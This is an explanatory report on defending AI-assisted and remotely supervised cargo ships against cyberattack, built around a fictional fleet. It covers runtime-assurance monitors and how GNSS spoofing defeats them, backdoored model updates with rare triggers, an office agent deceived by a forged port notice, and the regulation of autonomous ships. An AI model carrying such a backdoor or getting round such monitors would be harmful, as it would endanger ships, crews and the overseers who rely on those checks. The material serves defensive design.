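| 2: supervision of one process | Models detect early signs of a fault and alert operators | The engine-room display warns of a failing pump |
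| 3: supervision of a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions | The ship's maintenance computer suggests replacing the pump in the next port |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Language models and agents improve office work, possibly with data exported from OT | The office agent plans around the repair |

In most of these uses, the AI advises people, but collision-avoidance software on a feeder ship changes the rudder angle itself. The agencies advise caution with such active systems and recommend limiting what they can control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

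The agencies also prefer designs in which OT systems push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to them. A feeder ship could send engine readings through a one-way device to a maintenance model ashore. An attacker who took over that model could give bad maintenance advice but would have no connection through which to stop the engine.

A remotely supervised ship can't rely on one-way traffic alone, because it also has to receive routes and commands. The gateway for signed routes is a compromise that accepts one kind of file in a fixed format. Engineers can examine the small program that reads this file far more thoroughly than a general remote login. Maintenance staff who need more access could get a temporary connection, although opening it would cause delays in an emergency.

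CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds in advance for when a process should revert from failing AI to conventional automation or manual control. On the fictional line, a simple autopilot could hold a safe heading if the camera software stopped working, while the crew kept lookout. This fallback has to work without the satellite link or the AI supplier's servers. It also needs its own path to the steering gear, or an intruder in the AI computer could disable the autopilot too. A crewless ship needs another fallback, such as slowing down or anchoring where the water allows it.

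### A monitor between the AI and the rudder

Reverting to conventional control helps only if it happens early enough. Runtime assurance addresses this by pairing the AI with a simple monitor and a backup controller that engineers can verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers, describes it as a filter between the main controller and the machine. In the version called Simplex, the monitor switches to the backup when necessary. Another version changes the AI's command only as much as safety requires.

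Let x be the ship's current state, meaning its position, heading and speed, and let u be the AI's command. R(x, u) contains every state the ship could pass through before the next check, whatever the wind and current do within set limits. S contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the ship safe. The monitor accepts the command only if

R(x, u) ⊆ S

so that every reachable state is one from which the backup can still succeed. If the ship starts in S, an accepted command leaves it in S at the next check. If the monitor rejects a command, the backup takes over while it can still keep the ship safe. The argument makes no assumption about the AI, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every command.

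Suppose a feeder ship approaches a sandbank at 12 knots, or about 6.2 metres per second. The monitor checks every ten seconds, the backup needs 800 metres to stop the ship, and the position may be wrong by 20 metres. These values are invented. The monitor can accept a command to hold course and speed only if the distance to the bank is at least

62 + 20 + 800 = 882 metres.

Below that distance the backup stops the ship, however confident the AI is that the way is clear.

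Suppose GNSS spoofing makes the ship appear 500 metres farther from the bank than it is. If the monitor uses the same position as the AI, it intervenes at a displayed distance of 882 metres, when the true distance is 382. The backup needs 800 metres, so the ship runs aground even though all three parts work as designed.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of mobile-phone networks, explains why such a failure is abrupt. Earlier guarantees assumed that measurement errors were zero or random. Engineers can add a margin, like the 20 metres above, to allow for random errors, but an attacker can choose an error larger than any margin.

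The monitor therefore needs at least one source of position data that the same attack can't reach, such as radar ranges to a charted coast or depth soundings. A second GNSS receiver doesn't count if the same false signal reaches both antennas. If radar gave the true distance and the monitor always used the shorter of the two distances, it would intervene 500 metres earlier and the ship would stop in time.

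*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) develops this idea for drones. The software works out which states are plausible if some sensor readings are false, and permits only commands that are safe in all of them. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a drone. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) proves that this protects the machine against any false signal, provided that enough sensors remain uncompromised to work out the state and that some command is safe in every plausible state. In a narrow channel, there may be no such command if one sensor places the ship near the left bank and another places it near the right.

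A cautious monitor also lets an attacker stop the ship without running it aground, by making one sensor falsely report a nearby bank. In open water this causes a delay, but in a busy strait a sudden stop endangers the ships behind. Traffic makes the set S hard to calculate as well, because other ships move and may not follow the rules.

Runtime assurance still seems the most promising defence for physical AI, mainly because engineers can check a small monitor much more thoroughly than a large neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a complement to testing where engineers cannot fully verify the learned parts. No public test found so far has measured how well it works on a cargo ship under attack.

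### Authenticating signals, models and updates

Better sensors give the monitor less false data to detect. Since July 2025, the European satellite system Galileo has offered authentication of its navigation messages. Each message carries a code that the satellite calculated with a secret key. The satellite discloses the key only later, so a spoofer can't get it in time to forge the code. Civilian GPS signals have no comparable authentication, so a receiver that trusts both systems equally gains little from this protection.

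An attacker can still falsify a ship's position by recording authentic satellite signals and replaying them with different delays, because authenticating the message doesn't prove when the signal left the satellite. A receiver calculates its position from the signals' travel times, and an extra delay of one millionth of a second adds about 300 metres to a measured distance. Ships therefore need the radar and depth checks even if their receivers authenticate the messages.

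iTrust, SUTD also recommends authenticating AIS messages, but a shipping line can't do this alone because other ships would have to sign their broadcasts. Size is an obstacle as well. A standard AIS position report has 168 bits, while a common modern signature has 512. Until shipping adopts a new standard, AIS remains information to compare with radar.

Software is easier to authenticate because developers and ships have time to exchange keys. Before installing a file, the ship can calculate its hash, a short fingerprint, and compare it with the one the developer published. This detects an altered model or update only if the attacker couldn't also replace the published hash. A digital signature is stronger because the attacker would need the developer's private key to forge it. The ship should check both the collision-detection model and the program around it this way.

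To guard against malicious code that the developer signed without noticing, the fictional line could install each update on one ship first, monitor it for a week, and keep the previous version on board. This would limit a bad update to one ship if the fault appears within the week. A backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger would still reach all 20 ships, and an urgent security fix would reach 19 of them a week late.

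**Component lists** help after somebody discovers a problem, though they can't reveal a flaw that nobody knows about. A software bill of materials lists the packages and versions in a product. When attackers published altered versions of LiteLLM, a company with such lists could have searched them for the affected versions, while others had to ask every vendor. CISA and its partners advise buyers to demand these lists, along with details of where a product's AI models come from and where they run. For the office agent, a useful list would also record the model version and the data used to fine-tune it.

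**Replaceable cryptography** matters because a feeder ship delivered in 2026 may still be sailing in 2046. By then, a large quantum computer might be able to forge the signatures in common use today, which would let an attacker sign a false update in the manufacturer's name. In a 2024 draft, the US standards agency NIST proposed to disallow the affected methods after 2035, when the ship would be nine years old.

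Buyers can ask for equipment that lets an update replace its signature method and has enough memory and processing power for the new one. ML-DSA, a newer standard designed to resist quantum computers, needs at least 2,420 bytes per signature, compared with 64 for a common current method. The larger signature is trivial in a software update of several hundred megabytes but could be a problem for a small sensor. The change also needs protection, because an attacker could send an instruction to return to the old method if the equipment accepts unsigned ones.

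### Should a language model ever make a safety decision?

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. This does not rule out smaller predictive models, which the same guidance says can help keep equipment in a safe state.

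Christensen and colleagues address a different weakness by letting a vision-language model choose the manoeuvre after an alarm. Conventional navigation software can detect an object and calculate a path around it, but it can't infer that a diver's flag means people are under the water or that a burning boat needs more distance than a buoy. Programmers can't list every such situation in advance.

At least 11 people per scene judged which of the available manoeuvres were acceptable. With the best model, the system chose an acceptable one in 27 of 40 harbour scenes, compared with 18 for a simple rule to hold position. That is a useful improvement, but the sample is small and the model still chose badly in about a third of scenes. The 27 also came from a majority vote over three calls, whereas the system on the water made only one. The best model took 16 seconds on average, during which a feeder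 ship at 12 knots would travel about 100 metres.

Bounded authority, as on the research vessel, looks like a compromise. The model can only choose from a list of manoeuvres that ordinary software has already checked, so the agencies could regard that software as making the safety decision, and developers would still be able to use the model's understanding of unusual scenes.

The software can remove only dangers it recognises. It can exclude a path across land, but it treats a path over a diver as open water because it relies on the model to recognise the diver's flag. When Christensen and colleagues ranked all answers by how well they described the hazard, 64% of those for diver flags fell into the lowest quarter, compared with 1% for fires. Bounded authority therefore gives good protection against groundings and collisions with visible objects, but much less in the situations that are the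 main reason for using the model.

A ship's size also affects which options are on the list. The research vessel can hold its position with thrusters, so stopping is nearly always one of them. A loaded feeder ship needs hundreds of metres to stop and may then drift into danger, so its list may contain no option that is safe in every case.

A stricter limit would suit the feeder ships better for now. The model could raise an alarm, describe what it detects and suggest a lower speed, but it couldn't cancel another system's alarm or change course. A false sign might then cause unnecessary alarms, and a missed diver's flag would leave the ship no worse off than one without the model. This would satisfy the agencies' advice, since people and conventional software would still make the safety decision. Developers would lose the automatic manoeuvre before the operator takes over, which matters less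 the faster a person can respond.

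## Can crews and remote operators notice a compromise and take over?

Many of the defences described so far rely on a person, such as an officer who rejects a bad route, a planner who telephones the port, or an operator ashore who overrides a manoeuvre. They work only if that person realises something is wrong in time to act.

### What mariners say they would do

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have published two interview studies on this subject. The first, *A Sea of Cyber Threats* (Raymaker, Pickren and colleagues, 2025), drew on interviews with 21 officers from cargo, passenger, research, cable-laying and military ships. Ten had experienced interference with GPS, AIS or radar. One, whose ship had met AIS spoofing near Taiwan, said the bridge team needed "a concerted effort" to convince themselves that the AIS data wasn't real. Another had a chart display that didn't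 accept manually entered positions, so the crew couldn't correct the ship's displayed position after spoofing.

Fourteen of the 21 mariners said their ships had no plan for a cyberattack, and many relied on a vague instruction to call the IT department. Mariners often expected to improvise if navigation systems behaved strangely, according to Georgia Tech (2026). All 21 said their training was mainly about email and USB sticks. Nine of the 11 who had never experienced an attack felt confident about handling one, compared with only two of the 10 who had.

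The second study, *Batten the Hatches* (Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues, 2026), interviewed 20 people who served or worked on US military ships, 15 of them from the Coast Guard. Sixteen also talked through three imagined incidents: GPS spoofing in clear weather, loss of propulsion control in heavy traffic, and failure of all electronic navigation in a busy channel at night. The table shows how many participants mentioned each action.

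| Action | Participants (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Look for physical damage | 15 |
| Switch to a backup system | 12 |
| Prepare the anchor | 10 |
| Call extra people to help | 10 |
| Restart the affected system | 10 |
| Warn nearby ships | 9 |
| Check satellite numbers, signal strength or precision | 6 |

All but one participant put safe navigation first, usually by slowing down or heading for open water or an anchorage. They looked for a cause later and mostly treated the incident as an equipment failure. One officer would assume it was "anything but cyber at first". Only one participant said they would assume an attack when the navigation screens failed.

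Navigating first protects the ship, but it may give an intruder in the propulsion system more time. A feeder ship with a reduced crew may also have nobody free to disconnect the shore link while others navigate.

Eighteen of the 20 participants expected to recognise an attack by an obvious failure, and only six emphasised comparing instruments. A false position may cause no obvious failure. Training hadn't prepared them for such an attack. Eighteen said their training didn't distinguish between IT and OT, and 17 called their cyber training absent, poor or a low priority. By contrast, 13 described robust training for physical threats. One had practised for fires and flooding daily, sometimes several times a day.

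Von Brock and colleagues recommend short drills on the first actions to take in a cyberattack and regular cross-checks of instruments. They also suggest that civilian companies without annual training adopt the US military's free 60-minute online course. The course seems a weak remedy, since 13 of their participants considered it largely irrelevant to work on a ship.

Interviews can reveal missing plans and mistaken beliefs, but they can't measure how quickly people would notice a real attack. Participants may remember past events incorrectly or describe what they should do rather than what they would do. Eighteen of the 20 military participants came through the researchers' professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, so they may be unusually interested in the subject. They also knew the interview was about cybersecurity. An officer on an ordinary night watch would probably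 be slower to suspect an attack.

### What people notice in a simulator

*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) gives a less flattering picture because it measured what seafarers did. The study put 30 qualified officers and 30 experienced cadets, one at a time, in a bridge simulator at Newcastle University. After 12.5 minutes, the compass guiding the autopilot began to drift, turning the ship to port by one degree a minute. A second compass still worked. The exercise ended 17.5 minutes after the drift began.

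Only 18 of the 60 people noticed the fault, and nine of those needed an alarm that sounded after 12.5 minutes of drift. The fastest person took 399 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, to notice. Three people completed every step needed to diagnose the fault.

The fault was an accident rather than an attack, but spoofing can push a ship off course just as gradually. With speed v and turning rate ω, the ship's distance from its intended track after time t is

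d = (v/ω)(1 − cos ωt)

At 15 knots, that gives about 180 metres when the fastest participant noticed, 630 metres when the alarm sounded and 1.2 kilometres at the end. In open water there would still be plenty of time to correct the error, but many channels are narrower than 630 metres.

Before the exercise, half the participants watched a five-minute video about attention and excessive trust in automation, and the other half watched one about how autopilots, electronic charts and radar work. Half of the first group noticed the drift, compared with a tenth of the second. This is a large difference for such a short video, but the participants had only just watched it, and nobody tested whether the effect lasts a week.

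In a second experiment, *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026), 61 certificated seafarers navigated a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait and encountered GNSS spoofing. Those given a cyber-awareness briefing compared instruments more often and completed more safe passages than those given a routine briefing. Again, the warning came just before the test, whereas a real crew may not need it for months.

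### Eight minutes to a sandbank

Suppose a feeder ship is heading for a sandbank 2 nautical miles away at 15 knots when an attacker falsifies its position. It will get there in 8 minutes. The time left over is

margin = D/v − (noticing + diagnosing + reaching the controls + link delay + turning)

where D is the distance to the bank and v is the ship's speed. Most of the times in the table are invented. The three minutes for the master come from Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, who surveyed 47 experienced masters. On average, the masters estimated that they needed about three minutes to get to the bridge in an emergency and understand the situation.

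| Minutes needed | Officer on the bridge | Officer calls the master | Operator ashore, delayed link | Link lost, automatic fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a problem | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Diagnose it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reach the controls | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait for the link | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turn the ship clear | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 8.5 | 3 |
| Left of the 8 minutes | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 5 |

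The operator ashore takes longer to notice because they are also watching other ships on the screen. The half-minute of link delay is the total for ten exchanges of three seconds each. A slow link therefore matters less in this example than a distracted operator. No public experiment found so far measures how link delay affects takeover of a cargo ship.

If the link fails completely, the operator can't help. In the last column, software on board waits one minute for a signal and then turns the ship by itself. This appears to be the fastest option, but the software reacts only to the lost link and does not detect the false position. If it uses that position to choose the turn, it may steer the ship onto the bank. It would not act if an attacker left the link working.

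Mariners' habit of acting before diagnosing saves the two minutes allowed for diagnosis, which leaves the officer with four minutes and the operator ashore with 1.5. Turning still requires knowing which way is safe, so slowing down is often a better first step. A ship already travelling at 7.5 knots would have 16 minutes instead of eight.

The masters gave their estimates from memory, and some needed longer than average to respond. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest estimate was ten minutes. They recalled having an average of 8.1 minutes to deal with the danger in their most stressful calls to the bridge, almost the same as in the example.

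Of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 said the officer's handover was effective, but only 18 said the bridge alarms were. An operator taking over a crewless ship would have no officer on board to give a handover.

### How many ships can one person supervise?

Remote operators sit near their controls, so they can take over faster than a master asleep in a cabin. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on highly automated inland vessels in which takeover could be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. Operators who supervise several ships also have to work out which one needs them.

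Veitch, Alsos and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 32 gamers and navigators (*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 2024). Each participant first took control when the automation reported a problem, and then had to detect a second problem without its help. The researchers varied the number of ships (one or three), the time available (20 or 60 seconds), the time spent watching beforehand (5 or 30 minutes) and whether software offered decision support.

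Performance fell when people had three ships to watch, had less time or lacked decision support. A longer watch of thirty minutes made people bored but had little effect on their performance. That is much shorter than a working shift, however, so the result doesn't show that boredom is harmless. Gamers and navigators did about equally well.

Detecting the second problem is more like detecting a cyberattack, because compromised automation may not report anything. Participants may have been quicker at it because they had already practised on the first problem.

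Some designers hope one operator can supervise more than three ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a proposal for six in quiet open water, with about ten minutes per ship each hour. Each ship would then go 50 minutes without a close look, and at 15 knots it would travel 12.5 nautical miles in that time. The review casts doubt on the proposal, noting that current displays make it hard to monitor even one crewless ship effectively.

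Experience with ships in service supports a more cautious view. In July 2025, Massterly, the Norwegian company that runs the remote operations centre for *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese*, received approval to operate one ship from shore. In October it received approval for two ships per operator, and in February 2026 it began a trial with three, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. Bridge crews stayed on board, so the trial can show whether one person can coordinate with three crews but not whether that person could replace them in an emergency.

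### When every vehicle asks for help

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when many automated vehicles need human help at the same time. Fortune (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, and that some of Waymo's driverless robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections where the traffic lights had failed.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and had the cars pull over and park.

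Press reports confirm that cars blocked traffic and that Waymo paused its service, but not that the backlog was the main cause. Waymo gave no figures for stalled cars, waiting times or staff on duty, and Fortune couldn't establish how many cars were on the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. Some cars may therefore have had trouble reaching the staff, a problem that more staff wouldn't fix even if they shortened the backlog.

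The fictional shipping line could face the same problem. If one operator can supervise six ships in quiet water, four operators are enough for all 20. But a faulty update could trigger help requests from all 20 ships at once. The operators can help four ships at a time, so if each request takes five minutes, the last four ships wait 20 minutes. At 15 knots, they travel 5 nautical miles in that time. Deciding which ships to help first would matter more than working slightly faster.

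Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can decide for themselves more often, which should reduce the backlog next time. On ships, removing confirmation requests would also remove a chance for somebody to notice an attack, so a shipping line should first find out which requests never lead to a correction.

### Losing the skills for manual control

Automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice, then hands control back when sensors disagree, traffic is heavy or equipment has failed, which is when the work is hardest. Supervisors get less practice as the automation improves.

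Five of the 21 mariners in Raymaker and colleagues' interviews worried that younger officers relied on electronic navigation at the expense of traditional skills. Some also regretted the loss of paper charts. In Von Brock and colleagues' study, five of 16 participants were uncomfortable sailing without GPS. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports on a survey of Norwegian ship officers. It quotes an officer who complained that crews were becoming lazy "because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything".

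Older officers have long complained about younger ones, and none of these studies followed the same people over several years. The Newcastle experiment shows that people overlook faults in automation, but not that automation has made them worse at noticing faults. That effect is still plausible enough to justify regular practice. Crews could steer by hand and fix their position from radar and landmarks on some watches each week, in good weather and with plenty of room.

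Operators ashore don't feel the ship roll or hear the engine change, and they see only what the cameras show. The gamers' good results suggest that people can learn to handle a short simulated emergency without years at sea, but not that a gamer would recognise from a slight vibration that a ship was entering shallow water.

### Where can the ship wait?

A fallback state gives people more time, but no single fallback is safe everywhere. The proposals below for the feeder ships draw on what the mariners did first.

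| Place | Suitable fallback | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Slow down and keep a heading away from land and traffic | Steering, an independent compass and radar | Help may take a day or longer to arrive |
| Channel | Continue slowly to a waiting area chosen in advance; anchor if that isn't possible | Engine, steering, and position from radar and depth | Other ships may be close behind |
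| Port | Wait outside; if already inside, stop with help from tugs | Radio contact with the port, and tugs nearby | There is little room before the ship hits a quay or another vessel |

Planners would have to choose these waiting areas before departure, for each leg of the voyage, because a ship in trouble may be unable to get instructions. The software must also be able to find a waiting area by radar and depth, in case the ship's position data is false. Runtime assurance can start the fallback, but someone has to decide which state is safe in each place.

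A crewless ship would also need to warn nearby ships and release its anchor automatically, even if an intruder controlled the main network. On a crewed ship, mariners can do both by hand, walking to the bow to release the anchor.

### Does removing the crew make a ship safer from attack?

Crew members can let attackers in. Ten participants in Raymaker and colleagues' study worried about phishing, and two had experienced it on board. Some crews taped passwords under keyboards or got around locks on USB ports. One participant recalled contractors asking to have their USB sticks plugged into ships' printers. A crewless ship has nobody on board to open email or connect a private phone.

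But staff ashore would still receive phishing emails, and one of their accounts may give an attacker access to many ships. Suppose each of the 20 feeder ships has 15 crew members, and each person has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker into their ship. The line can expect three incidents a year, each affecting one ship. If ten operators ashore replace the crews, with the same 1% chance each, the line can expect one incident in ten years, but the attacker could then reach all 20 ships. One of the mariners, who had already steered a vessel remotely, warned that if they could do it from a thousand miles away, "so can somebody else".

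Contractors would also still board in port, with no crew to watch them. It is also hard to replace what crew can do after an attack, such as looking out of the window, disconnecting a cable or running the engine from its local controls. Email and USB training makes crew less likely to let an attacker in, but does little to prepare them to respond when an attack succeeds.

Many of the security weaknesses a crew introduces are easier to fix than the problems of having no one aboard. A company can separate the crew's private internet access from the ship's controls, give each person a separate account and escort contractors. For now, a small crew with limited access and regular drills looks safer than no crew. That could change if fallbacks on crewless ships prove reliable under attack and no single account ashore can command the whole fleet.

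### Who would investigate and repair a crewless ship?

When military mariners suspect an attack, they rely on specialists ashore. One specialist told Von Brock and colleagues that after a call for help, "someone would be on the next flight". The crew of *VL Prosperity* could help the investigators who boarded it. On a crewless feeder ship, the boarding team would need its own navigator and engineer, and a safe way to climb aboard.

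If a ship stops 300 nautical miles from port, a tug from port travelling at 12 knots needs 25 hours to reach it. In a one-knot current, the ship will have drifted 25 nautical miles by then.

The team would first have to secure the ship and cut off remote access. It should then copy the computers' memory and logs before restarting anything, because a restart, though sensible for an ordinary fault, can erase traces of an intruder. Ten of the 16 military mariners would have tried a restart. Engineers would next install clean software and test the steering and engine by hand before reconnecting the ship to shore.

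The shipping line would need the manufacturers' help for much of this, since it may have neither clean copies of their software nor the knowledge to test them. If all 20 ships were affected, they would compete for the same few specialists. We have found no public account of a shipping company practising such a recovery on a crewless cargo ship. A company could start by practising on one ship at anchor, with its usual crew on board but told not to help unless safety requires it.

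## What do the rules require, and who bears the loss?

Shipping companies still largely decide for themselves whether to practise recovering a compromised ship. The first international safety code for autonomous ships recommends joint drills for crew and remote operators, but no government has to apply it yet. Most rules that already bind shipping companies concern conventional ships, ports or software in general.

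### The MASS Code

In May 2026, governments adopted IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) schedules a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, in force from 1 January 2032. Until then, governments are supposed to collect experience with the voluntary version. According to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), they ran out of time in May to plan how to do this. The committee responsible next meets from 14 to 18 December, so it has decided nothing further as of early December.

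The timetable may slip, as IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations considered it unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. But DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that governments may adopt the mandatory version before they have finished collecting experience. Binding rules could then be based on a few years of data from a small number of ships.

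The voluntary code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). It applies to individual functions, so a fully crewed ship can fall under it if software or remote operators have taken over part of the crew's work. Before the code applies, the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) has to decide that existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for that ship.

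The code probably doesn't cover some of the best-known ships in service. Japan's ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* carries passengers. The other three Japanese ships sail domestic routes, but the part of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, that defines the code's scope generally covers international voyages. Japan can still report its experience with these ships to the IMO, and has begun to do so.

On most points, the code sets a goal and leaves the method to the company and the flag state.

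| Subject | What the code recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Protect the ship and the remote operations centre from unauthorised access, detect intrusions, and plan for events that affect several systems at once | Which protections are sufficient, and how quickly the company must detect an intrusion |
| Software | Define the conditions in which each program may operate, test it throughout its life, and keep it auditable | How to test a model or its training data |
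| Connectivity | Keep full capacity after any single failure, and verify who sent the data and that nobody altered it | The longest acceptable delay or outage |
| Override | Let people take over immediately, through simple controls that are independent of the automated system | Whether a takeover over a slow satellite link counts as immediate |
| Records | Keep data for at least 30 days, including automated decisions | Whether this includes the logs of an agent in the fleet office |

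The code is most specific about a compromised remote operations centre. The company should be able to detect the breach early and cut off the centre's communications and control through a separate mechanism. The ship then enters a fallback state or is controlled from another location, and it reconnects only after someone confirms the centre is secure. On the fictional shipping line, this would limit the worst common-mode failure, but all 20 ships would need somewhere safe to wait at the same time.

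A human master is always responsible for the ship. If anyone is on board, the master must be there too. Otherwise the master can work ashore, and several masters can take turns during a voyage. The code's chapters on oversight and staffing don't limit how many ships one master may be responsible for, although a flag state may review its approval when a centre takes on another ship.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, found a contradiction in a late draft of the code, which defines autonomous systems as working without human intervention yet demands human oversight. This is partly a matter of wording, since software can choose a course by itself while a person remains able to stop it. A harder practical problem is that, under the text IMO adopted, crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over "without risk to the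 outcome of the task". Given the Newcastle simulator results, it is hard to see how a company could promise this.

### The rules that already bind

Suppose the fictional line has its head office in the European Union, sails internationally and ordered its ships in 2025. The table lists the main rules it would encounter.

| Rule | Whom or what it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk in safety management (IMO) | Companies that operate ships under the International Safety Management (ISM) Code | From the first annual audit after 1 January 2021 |
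| E26 and E27 (classification societies) | New ships and the computer systems on board | Construction contracts signed from 1 July 2024 |
| US Coast Guard cybersecurity rule | US-flagged ships, and US port and offshore facilities, that need a security plan | Incident reports from 16 July 2025; staff training by 12 January 2026; cybersecurity officer, assessment and plan by 16 July 2027 |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Medium-sized and large shipping companies and ports, but not individual ships | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
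| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of hardware and software for the EU market, except marine equipment under a separate EU law | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) | For this fleet, mainly suppliers of general-purpose AI models | Since 2 August 2025 |

**Safety management.** The ISM Code, which is mandatory under SOLAS, requires companies to have documented procedures for operating their ships safely, and auditors check them. A 2017 IMO resolution encouraged flag states to ensure that these procedures address cyber risks. The resolution is only a recommendation, but a flag state that follows it can withhold the certificate a company needs to operate. The IMO's cyber risk guidelines are also voluntary. In IACS's *Proposed improvements to MSC-FAL.1/Circ.3/Rev.2* (2024), classification societies asked for more detailed guidelines, citing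 ships' growing connectivity. The latest revision of the guidelines, from May 2026, only adds a reference to a ports association's guidelines, according to the IMO.

E26 and E27 are much more concrete. Under E26, the shipyard has to list the ship's computer systems, divide the network into security zones and control the connections between them. The design must also allow crew to operate essential equipment locally or by hand, and to restore systems after an attack. E27 covers individual systems, including their user accounts, malware protection, logs and secure updates. A ship that fails these requirements may not get its class certificate, and without one its owner will struggle to insure it. Ships from older contracts don't have to comply, so two sister ships can have very different protection if the owner ordered one in 2023 and the other in 2025.

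**The US rule** regulates daily operations more closely. It requires multi-factor authentication, separation of IT from OT, and two cybersecurity drills a year. Martin discusses it in connection with the *VL Prosperity* breach, but the tanker flew the Liberian flag, and the rule doesn't apply to foreign ships. The Texas terminal waiting for the oil would normally have to comply. The Coast Guard can still board a foreign ship and keep it out of port if it considers the ship dangerous.

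**EU law** applies to the fictional line mainly through its office and its suppliers. Under NIS2, the company must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. In a draft submission to the IMO, the European Commission argues that the Cyber Resilience Act will help shipping companies meet these supply-chain duties, because buyers will know that manufacturers take security updates seriously. This may be true of the office agent's software, but ship radars and AIS equipment usually fall under the separate marine equipment law, so the act's assurance does not cover some of the most important equipment.

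The AI Act does even less for navigation. It leaves AI in marine equipment to the separate law on that equipment, and its list of high-risk uses includes road traffic but not shipping. The Act does require suppliers of very capable general-purpose models to protect those models against theft and tampering. This indirectly helps the office agent, but doesn't determine which tools the fictional shipping line may connect to the agent.

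### Three failures in the fictional fleet

| Failure | Rules that apply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A false port notice deceives the office agent | NIS2 and safety management for the company; master's approval of the route under the MASS Code | A binding limit on the agent's permissions, or a duty to confirm the notice with the port |
| A poisoned update makes the collision-avoidance software miss certain boats | E27 for the supplier's updates; possibly the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027; a new inspection under the MASS Code | A test that would find a rare trigger, or a duty to try the update on one ship first |
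| Spoofing shifts the ship's position | Watchkeeping rules for the crew; the MASS Code's goals for data quality and fallback | A duty for automated navigation to check satellite positions against radar or depth |

**The office agent.** The MASS Code's best protection here is that automated navigation may use a voyage plan, or a change to one, only after the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. But the master won't discover that the notice is false unless somebody calls the port. On a crewless ship, the master may work in the same building as the planners and read the same forged email. The cyber agencies' guidance would keep the agent away from such decisions, but it isn't binding.

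Under the MASS Code, a software change that may affect security can count as a major modification, which requires a new survey (an inspection by the flag state or a classification society). The surveyor's tests could still miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

If stricter rules required a survey of each ship every time the supplier retrained its detection model, monthly retraining would mean 240 surveys a year for the line. The line would probably install fewer updates and leave known flaws open for longer. Inspecting how the supplier trains, tests and releases its models would be more practical, though it depends on the supplier's honesty.

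The MASS Code's call for authenticated data covers traffic between the ship and the remote operations centre, not the satellite signals that the ship uses to find its position. The fallback provisions may not help, because they apply when a ship leaves the conditions it was designed for, and a ship receiving spoofed signals may not detect that it has left them. International watchkeeping rules require officers to check the ship's position frequently with whatever aids are necessary. The MASS Code merely allows flag states to consider applying those rules to staff ashore.

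A remedy for false AIS messages is more likely. In May governments approved a successor to AIS, the VHF data exchange system (VDES), which IMO says adds authentication to reduce spoofing. Ships may carry VDES instead of AIS from 1 January 2028, but DNV notes that this is voluntary. Authentication could expose an invented ship, but a real ship with a spoofed GNSS receiver would still broadcast the wrong position in a validly authenticated message.

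### Who pays when one ship runs aground?

Suppose a feeder ship follows a false position onto a reef. The hull is damaged, fuel leaks and part of the cargo is lost. The shipping line would normally have hull insurance for the ship and liability insurance for claims by others, and the cargo owners would have their own policies.

Under the Bunkers Convention of 2001, a shipowner is liable for fuel pollution even without being at fault. One of the few exceptions is for damage caused wholly by a third party who intended it. This defence is hard to use, because if the crew could have noticed the false position on the radar, a court may decide that the attacker wasn't the only cause. Friedman questions whether a spill caused by autonomous technology counts as pollution under the law of the sea, which defines pollution as something humans introduce. This doubt affects states' duties more than compensation,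 since the owner's liability for fuel pollution doesn't depend on who was steering.

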